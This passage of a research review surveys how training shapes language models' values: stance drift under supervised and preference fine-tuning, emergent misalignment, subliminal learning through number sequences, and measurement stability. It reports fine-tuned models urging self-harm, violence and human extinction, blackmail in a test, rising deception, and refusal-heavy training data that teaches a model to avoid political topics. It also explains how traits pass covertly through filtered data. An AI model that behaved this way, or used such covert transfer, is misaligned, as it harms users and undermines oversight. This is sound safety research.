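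Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances early in training. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15, while the probability of a neutral answer hardly rose. These shifts match the training data, where 72.3% of the WildChat examples related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive.

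In a sample of neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals or near-refusals, which the researchers attribute to the GPT-3.5 model that wrote them. A developer who uses WildChat to teach a model to follow instructions can therefore also teach it another company's policy of avoiding political topics.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used sets of paired answers. They compared DPO with two other methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older form of reinforcement learning, maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model:

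loss = −log σ((β/|y₁|) log π(y₁ | x) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂ | x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and dividing by it keeps length from deciding the comparison. γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one. Once its lead exceeds γ, training does less to widen the gap.

The researchers conclude that preference optimization causes little or no drift, because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style rather than stance. But some of their results show more than a little drift. SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

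To find out what the methods do when the answers differ in stance, the team had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The table gives the rise in the probability of the rewarded stance for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat:

| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
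| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

With the same data, DPO changed the model's stance far more than the other two methods did. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards but only partly instils others. The immigration results fit this, but on abortion and climate action, DPO moved the model at least as far towards opposition as towards support.

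The team attributes PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed more drift. But when the same model had trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO, so PPO doesn't always preserve what the model learned in SFT. The learning rate was also 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. These settings are customary for each method, so the results may match what developers will see, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective.

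In both studies, SFT readily moved a model towards the opinions in its data, and DPO could also move it a long way when the paired answers took opposite sides. Their findings seem to conflict on how much preference training matters in general. Liu and colleagues found that DPO exaggerated a majority about as much as SFT did, while *Value Drifts* found that preference training usually changed little after SFT. The data can explain this difference, since every pair in Liu and colleagues' study set one group's opinion against the other's, and few pairs in UltraFeedback do.

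The two studies' results on reinforcement learning are harder to compare. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with no penalty for moving away from the earlier model, while the PPO runs had one. One study also measured multiple-choice answers, and the other measured the stance of free text. SFT always came first in both, so neither study can separate the effect of SFT from the effect of being the first stage.

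A result from much larger models supports the emphasis on SFT. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task, these models behaved much like the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers do not extend the finding to other companies' models.

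In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that filtering out SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove the trait. The traits it examined include expressing negative emotion and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. A model may learn a trait even from examples that do not visibly display it.

### Training on one kind of bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a dramatic case of a model learning more than its examples show. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money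 and arguing for wiping out humanity.

The control experiments help explain what the model had learned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. The original data differed in what the code implied about the assistant, which gave users flawed code they had not asked for.

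Later researchers produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Even data expressing a taste for unpopular art and music can have some effect, although it contains nothing harmful.

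### Do these models share a direction?

One explanation is that different kinds of harmful training strengthen the same direction in the model's hidden states. Researchers compute this direction as the difference between the average hidden states for misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice nearly match, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing the direction at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

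This would also explain why the model doesn't just learn to give bad financial advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, argue that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* summarises the reasoning: the general solution is more stable, has a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. A model that becomes harmful only about money has to learn both to be harmful and to limit the harm to financial questions, and the training data contain no examples that teach it the limit.

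Another explanation is that the model infers what kind of character the assistant is. This fits both the educational control and an experiment without fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of harmful advice into a prompt, either as earlier answers by the assistant or as documents. With financial advice, 32.4% of the scored replies to other questions were misaligned when the advice appeared as the assistant's answers, compared with 0.7% when it appeared as documents. The content was the same, so the difference came from presenting it as the assistant's own behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, because the shared direction may be how the model represents such a character.

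Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute both in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that the directions were similar only when the training data had a similar format. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the cosine was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.28%.

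They also found that the effect weakens as prompts get farther from the training data. For each of 822 user prompts, they measured how far the original model's hidden state was from the average for the training prompts, then had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful the fine-tuned model's reply was. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that hidden states from before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned the answers would be afterwards.

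The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the reply to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 before computing it, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer that gave the best result.

They argue against the character account by noting that distance predicted harm much less consistently in models prompted to be evil. But a character that the model infers from examples might well appear more strongly in situations like those examples, so the spread of harm can depend on distance and still involve a character. The low cosines are better evidence against a single direction for all misalignment, though *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that a direction computed this way may also capture differences in content or style.

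### How widely the effect replicates

Most studies have used the eight open-ended questions from the original experiment or an extended set of 56. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a much broader test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test items on the subject of the training data. The score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible:

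shift = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 20% to 40% scores 0.25. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shifts. Some of Ministral's shift may be a loss of ability, since its capability test scores fell by 6.7 points. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may mean only that the fine-tuning method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, left out most of the layers that combine information across tokens.

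The insecure-code dataset had little effect in this test. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the original questions, though it raised discrimination by 0.18. The test used one light round of fine-tuning on open models, with a single run for each combination, so the result doesn't contradict the original finding for GPT-4o. It does mean that developers can't assume every narrow flaw in the data will spread widely.

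Fine-tuned models with the same score on the original questions often behaved differently on the broader test, with 68% of such pairs differing by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. Deception rose in every model, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons rose least.

### Evidence of links between values

Emergent misalignment is evidence that fine-tuned models use something in common across areas such as insecure code and violence. If a model stored its rules against these separately, training it to break one would leave the other intact. This evidence comes from behaviour, since changing one part of the model's conduct changes others that the training data never mention, whereas a probe shows only that a concept is readable. In a milder example, training a model on one party's view of some issues also shifted its answers to survey questions on issues the training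 did not cover.

The Llama 3.3 70B experiment comes closest to testing such a link directly. After training on risky financial advice, the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model with an honesty direction extracted before that training. Two versions of the steering raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, and reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%. Honesty and general good conduct therefore overlap in this model but are not the same, because more than half of the misaligned answers remained even when the model scored higher on honesty than it originally had.

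The areas could be linked by a shared representation that isn't specifically moral, such as one of the assistant's character, of helpfulness to the user, or of good and bad answers in general. The last is plausible because Cho and colleagues found that moral, grammatical and economic value overlap in Qwen2.5 7B. The uneven results across behaviours are also evidence against a single mechanism controlling all values. Format also mattered, which suggests that some links depend on how the examples look as well as on what they mean.

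## What architecture, size and initial weights contribute

Two developers who use the same corpus and fine-tuning data can still end up with different models, because their networks may differ in type or size, start from different random weights, or receive the text in a different order. Researchers have measured how these factors affect skills such as answering science questions, but have rarely measured their effect on values. The most striking evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's preference by training on number sequences.

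### How each factor could matter

Most current language models are one-directional, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. BERT is bidirectional and also uses the tokens that follow. In "Mercy is weakness, said the tyrant", a one-directional model computes its hidden state for "weakness" without information about the speaker, while a bidirectional model can represent the word as a tyrant's opinion. Dense networks use all their weights for every token, while mixtures of experts, like OLMoE, use only some of them. A mixture of experts might process sermons and contracts with different weights, and so represent fairness less consistently across the two than a dense network would.

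A model's size limits how many statistical patterns it can store. If a small model keeps only the strongest patterns, as word embeddings with few dimensions do, it might separate good from bad but lose a weaker contrast, such as loyalty versus authority.

The theory of word embeddings suggests that random starting weights have little effect on how values relate to one another. Training makes the inner products W Wᵀ match the word statistics, and rotating every embedding by the same rotation Q leaves them unchanged:

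(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = W Q Qᵀ Wᵀ = W Wᵀ

Two training runs can place "kindness" and "fairness" the same distance apart while giving both words completely different coordinates. In a transformer, however, different starting weights could also lead to different relations between the words.

The order of documents in pretraining and the order of post-training stages could both matter, because later updates can overwrite earlier ones.

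### Why released models cannot separate these factors

Released models that differ in architecture usually differ in training text and methods too, as Llama and Gemma do, so comparing their values cannot isolate the effect of architecture. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier comparisons of one-directional and bidirectional models for the same reason, since the models differed in size, data and training recipe.

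A controlled experiment would train several types of network, each at several sizes, on the same documents in the same order and with the same objective. It would repeat each run from several sets of random initial weights, and separately with the documents reshuffled. Every model would then get the same post-training and the same tests of values. Researchers would compare any difference between architectures or sizes with the variation between repeated runs, because the difference means little if repeated runs of a single design vary as much.

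No published study seems to have done this for values. The closest models are from Weller and colleagues, who trained pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion weights on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in a pair share their data, layers and training recipe, but one attends only to earlier tokens and predicts the next one, while the other attends in both directions and fills in hidden tokens. The pairs therefore differ in both attention and training objective. This is hard to avoid, because a model that already has the next token in its input learns nothing from predicting it.

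These differences had lasting effects on the models' skills. Weller and colleagues trained the one-directional models on another 50 billion tokens with the fill-in objective. After this training, the model with 1 billion weights still did worse than a bidirectional model with 400 million on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Running the moral foundations probes on these pairs would show whether the arrangement of values differs too.

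The evidence that network type affects values is very weak so far. Loyalty and authority lie close together in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, which is some indirect evidence that different networks tend to reach the same solution. But these families all learned from large web corpora, so similar text could explain the similarity equally well.

### Training the same network again

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied random variation in *PolyPythias* by training small language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds each. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, and here it set both the starting weights and the order of the training text. Accuracy was similar across seeds, with two outliers among the 50 runs.

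Individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is when models guess randomly among four options, two models trained from different random seeds would agree on about 63% of the questions. Two models can therefore have the same average score but often disagree on particular questions. A study that tests only one model of each kind could easily miss a similar disagreement about values.

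Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. Probes could predict sentiment and topic about equally well from each seed's hidden states, but this doesn't establish that the models represent these concepts the same way. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared internal organisation in *Embryology of a Language Model* and found it very similar across four seeds of a model with 3 million weights. They examined how the model handles word endings, numerals and spaces, which may be a poor guide to how it handles fairness.

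The random seed can matter more in small models than in larger ones. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether the same small models could continue a repeated sequence. Some seeds of the smallest models never learned to, but all ten seeds did at 160 and 410 million weights, and larger models learned earlier on average. If comparing two outcomes depends on skills that appear in this way, larger models would choose more coherently even if their priorities were the same. There is fairly strong evidence that size affects coherence, but little evidence that it changes which values a model favours. Llama models ranked "Freedom" higher than Gemma models did at every size compared.

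In the ten-seed runs, starting weights and data order changed together. The same project released other models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that these models all had the same starting weights, and had to train replacements. The effect of document order on values is therefore almost untested. There is much better evidence that the order of post-training stages matters, because Liu and colleagues found that reversing the order of DPO and GRPO changed how far a model exaggerated a majority.

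Liu and colleagues also repeated their post-training with three seeds, which changed the data shuffling, the starting values of the added weights and the answers sampled for GRPO. Agreement with Democrats typically varied by 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and training path. The exaggeration appeared with every seed, but a difference of a few points between two runs could easily be due to chance.

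### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might reply with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. They discarded any reply that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but was never told that it loved owls. After fine-tuning, it often named the owl as its favourite animal. The effect also occurred when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the teacher's trait was misaligned behaviour.

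Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and a teacher that favoured cats. Each student trained on 25,800 number sequences, then answered 50 versions of the favourite-animal question 20 times each. A student trained through a rank-1 adapter, a small set of added weights that can change each of the model's weight matrices in only one direction, named cats in 87% of its answers. Another, trained by updating all its weights, named cats in 3%.

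Results like these led Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, to conclude that the effect depends on such adapters, known as LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagree, because updating all the weights also transferred the preference strongly when they used 500,000 sequences. Nief and colleagues also found that the preference can depend heavily on the prompt. One student was trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to preference questions under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen.

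Control experiments rule out the simplest explanations of how a teacher's numbers pass on a preference, such as liking cats. Training on just any numbers is not enough. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when students were trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, their hidden states barely moved in the direction associated with the preference. The order of the numbers can also matter, which it should not if particular numbers were a code for an animal. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. Tang and colleagues found an exception in Pythia models with 160 million weights, where sequences that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect.

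### Why shared weights help

The explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave concerns gradients. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that a small change Δ gave the teacher its preference. Let J be the table of how fast each number-related output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on number prompts then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

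δ = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, Δ. If Δ changed the number outputs at all, the step moves the student partly along Δ, whatever the numbers are about. If Δ was a small gradient step towards a preference for owls, the student's step also increases the student's preference for owls.

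An invented example shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose that raising the weight w₁ strengthens a model's preference for owls, and that the model writes the number 7 more often when the score 2w₁ + w₂ is higher. Raising the teacher's w₁ makes it write more 7s. Training a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's output raises both of the student's weights, which also strengthens its preference for owls. In a network with different starting weights, the score for 7 might be −2w₁ + w₂. Matching the extra 7s would then lower w₁ and weaken the student's preference for owls.

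*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this argument covers one small step from the shared weights, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned from labelled digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%.

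The cosine between the gradient for matching the spare outputs and the gradient for classifying digits averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive at 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part at each step, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but its accuracy fell to 10%, so a tiny overlap can add up to a large effect.

In most experiments with language models, the teacher's preference comes from a prompt, so the teacher's weights have not changed. Blank and colleagues found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's hidden states, and the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the preference transfers poorly between them.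 A vector extracted from OLMo 3 7B made that model worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

### How necessary is a shared start?

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers mostly failed between different base models. Feng and colleagues measured the difference by training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

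Tang and colleagues separated the parts of a shared start, using base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted the students whose probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal was higher than that of every control student, then measured the rise for those students alone:

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise for those students, in points |
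|---|---|---|
| Pythia: whole model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: whole model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
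| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, but it is usually much weaker without them. The medians leave out the students that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

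Sharing the random starting weights helped in Pythia but gave no advantage over sharing the corpus in OLMo. In both families, sharing the whole pretrained model mattered far more than either. But transfer was still weak when the teacher and student started from identical weights taken from early in Pythia's pretraining, even though the teacher had a nearly perfect preference for its animal.

These experiments are strong evidence that a model's weights before fine-tuning affect what it learns from the data. But those weights contain what the model learned in pretraining. The evidence that the original random weights determine a model's values is still weak.

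### Opinions passed between model families

Results from Liu and colleagues seem to contradict the claim that student and teacher must start from the same weights. The researchers trained pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models to lean towards opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each model then answered 5,000 questions from each of MMLU (a knowledge test), WinoGrande (which tests what a word in a sentence refers to) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The researchers trained smaller student models on these answers, with no explicit opinion questions, and compared the students' opinions.

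The preference gap is the agreement with one group among students of the teacher that favoured it, minus the agreement among students of the opposing teacher. This cancels out any leaning the student already had. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Questions covered in the teachers' training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
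| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every student model, question set and pair of groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But on the covered questions, the students' gaps were only 2% to 9% of the teachers'. This fits the weak transfer between model families in the number experiments. No student had the same starting weights as the teachers, not even Llama 3.2 3B, which is a different size. Training a student from Llama 3.1 8B itself would test the gradient argument, which predicts that such a student would acquire much more of the leaning.

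The task data may also contain traces of the opinions, which any model could learn from. The opinion training changed how often the teachers picked each numbered option. On WinoGrande, where "1" is correct for 51% of the questions, the share of "1" answers ranged from 13% to 95% across teachers. In the religion data, one group's usual answer had the higher number on 67% of the covered questions, so a student that learned to pick higher numbers would seem to share that group's opinions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because leanings also passed through MMLU, which has lettered options, and GSM8K, where the teachers wrote out their solutions.

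A teacher's opinions could more obviously affect its answers on MMLU, which includes questions on moral disputes and US foreign policy, even though the test treats these as matters of knowledge. Liu and colleagues did not report results without such subjects.

Traces can also be hard to notice in ordinary writing. Feng and colleagues examined data from an experiment in which a teacher model that favoured Catholicism answered everyday requests, and filters removed any answer that seemed to refer to it. About one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated new data and filtered it with a different model, students named Catholicism about half as often, though this was a single run. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary language carried a trait between architectures. That work suggests that earlier attempts mostly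 failed partly because they used numbers.

The training signal can carry a trace that is missing from the text. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write the text themselves and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Students acquired preferences from teachers built on a different model about as readily as from teachers built on their own. The teacher's probabilities covered animal names even where the text mentioned no animals. When the researchers left those names out of the training signal, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million, but some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model.

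## How stable the measured values are

Every attempt to trace a value-like pattern to its source relies on a measurement, and a different way of asking might have given a different result. Researchers check this by changing something about the question and asking again. These are the main tests, from the smallest change to the largest:

| What changes | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompt, sampled again | The model's preference is weak or absent |
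| Order or labels of the options | The answer reflects a position or a letter |
| Wording, with the same meaning | The answer depends on particular words |
| Response format, such as a rating instead of a choice | The format produces part of the result |
| Language | Text in different languages taught the model different values, or the translation changed the question |
| Deployment context, such as a news article | A result from one task may not hold in another |
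| From a stated preference to an action | The measured value does not guide behaviour |

The earlier tests provide a baseline for interpreting each later one. If a model's answers vary by ten percentage points when nothing changes, a ten-point difference between two languages is not evidence that language affects the answers.

### Asking again, reordering and rewording

Variation between samples doesn't necessarily mean that a preference is unstable. If a model picks one outcome in 60% of samples every time a researcher repeats the experiment, it has a weak but stable preference. Some of the "swing" that Zhang and colleagues saw on repeated questions may be this kind of variation.

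The order of the options can matter a great deal. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and found large position biases in several of them. They corrected for this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first task over second) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + α)

The strengths of the two tasks are θ₁ and θ₂, and α is the advantage of coming first. With α = 1, a model would pick the first of two equally strong tasks 73% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, so they could estimate the effect of order separately from the preference for a task.

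Survey questions usually have more than two options, so the order and labels of the options can affect answers more. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 World Values Survey questions to open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They reversed the labels, so that "Very important" moved from A to D, and replaced the letters with numbers. They also tried three prompt styles, one of which started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option". None of these changes alters the question, but the models, especially the smaller ones, often changed their answers.

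Counting changed answers can exaggerate a small shift, because a model that gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49% will switch its answer if each probability moves by two points. Shen and colleagues therefore also measured how far the whole set of probabilities moved. Most base models switched answers more often than their post-trained versions, even though their probabilities moved less, because the base models had started closer to a tie.

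The evidence on rewording is mixed. GPT-4o's scores for outcomes in *Utility Engineering* hardly depended on the phrasing, but GPT-5.1's ranking of moral statements changed a great deal when Zheng and colleagues reworded the task. This may be because the moral statements are probably much closer in score than the outcomes, so a small shift can reorder them.

### Changing the response format

Khan and colleagues compared the effect of question format with the differences between countries. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either the option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. Reversing the list or changing the reply format often moved a model's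 answers by more than that. A study could therefore conclude that a model resembles one country more than another only because of how the researchers listed the options.

They also tested a hiring task that did not mention values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. It produced 100 pairs for each of six dimensions on which the psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures. The models then rated the letters. Requiring them to reason before rating shifted their preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77, the largest effect in this test. It shifted their preference on power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy, by only 0.015.

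Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed the results on three of the six dimensions. Khan and colleagues treat these roles as interchangeable for judging a letter. But a coach may have good reason to judge it differently from an employer, so the changed results are weaker evidence of instability.

Format had its clearest effect on GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country. When given a "No preference" option, the model chose it for every pair of the 11 countries, and the ranking disappeared.

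The number of options also affects the measured values. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 1,079 dilemmas with six possible actions each, one for each moral foundation, including liberty. Models answered 42 questions per dilemma. They accepted or rejected each action on its own and chose from every pair, every set of three, and all six. Given all six actions, every model chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty.

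Some preferences depended on how many actions the model could choose from. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action from several but accepted it comparatively often when it was offered alone. Llama 3 70B often chose the authority action from several but tended to reject it when it was offered alone.

GPT-4o's answers may be consistent, since a person can approve of both tending a grave and feeding a child, yet always choose to feed the child when only one is possible. Llama's answers are harder to reconcile, because a model that rejects the authority action and accepts the care action when each is presented alone should not choose authority over care when offered both.

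The low rank of sanctity may also be partly due to the dilemmas. Jotautaitė and colleagues found it hard to create equally compelling actions for all six foundations, and care appears in 1,068 of the final dilemmas but sanctity in only 803.

### Unstable models and faulty instruments

When two measurements disagree, the model may have changed its answer, or the researchers may have scored the same answer differently. They can isolate the second cause by keeping the model's answers fixed and changing only the scoring.

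Researchers often read a model's answer from the probability it gives to the token "A". Shen and colleagues found that some models give more probability to a version of "A" with a space before it, which is a different token. Reading one version instead of the other could change more than half of a model's recorded answers, although the model had computed the same probabilities in both cases. Scoring the full text of each option, such as "A. Strongly agree", gave the steadiest results overall.

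Studies of free text usually use a second language model to judge how strongly a text expresses a value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using such judges on 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. In one, several models rated each text from −10 to 10, with negative scores for texts that oppose the value. In the other, the judges ranked small groups of texts, mostly pairs, and a generalisation of the Bradley–Terry model turned the rankings into scores on the same scale.

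| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Rate at which judges disagree on the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking helps because judges use the scale differently. Suppose one judge gives two texts 6 and 2, and a harsher judge gives them 1 and −3. They disagree about whether the second text supports the value, but both place the first text higher. Part of the fall in variance could mean only that the ranking scores are bunched closer together, so the closer agreement with people is better evidence that ranking helps. Even with ranking, judges disagreed on the sign of the score 29% of the time. An apparent change in the values a model expresses could therefore come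 from a change of judge.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

*Utility Engineering* gave GPT-4o the same forced choices in different languages and found that the scores fitted to its answers correlated strongly across them. In real conversations, Claude's warmth and rigour varied with the language. These findings are compatible because a forced choice records which outcome the model picks, not its tone when discussing that outcome.

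The task also changes in ordinary use. A user might never ask a chatbot which country is best but might ask for an article that has to favour one. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay the same across tasks. They put the same two-option questions to five models in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a vlog (a video diary), and a neutral version containing only the question.

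One line before the question named the context, and another after the options told the model to reason within that context. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing "A" or "B". The five models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes" or "cooler people", and two were objective, democracy and life expectancy. For each model, trait and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the context changed which countries won. The change was significant in 37% of the 300 comparisons, including 40% of those on subjective traits and 31% of those on objective traits, where established statistics should determine the answer.

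They then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with two smaller changes, one to the wording and one to the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is:

| Change | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the threshold used, about 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect. The paraphrase result is not clearly above chance either, because if the comparisons were independent, three or more out of 30 would be significant by chance about one time in five. Context produced 22 significant results, where chance would produce about three.

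Context also changed which group of countries a model favoured. Kerche and colleagues had earlier audited GPT-4o-mini and found a systematic preference for the Global North, the world's richer countries. In the new experiment, compared with their average across contexts, all five models leaned further towards the North under the neutral prompt and further towards the South in a vlog script. On subjective traits, the gap in average rank between the two groups changed by a mean of 1.9 positions across contexts. An audit that uses only bare questions is therefore likely to find more favouritism towards the North than users would see in other tasks.

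### How a ranking can hold while its parts move

The second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*. Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair in every context and fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each context, with "no change" fixed at zero. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

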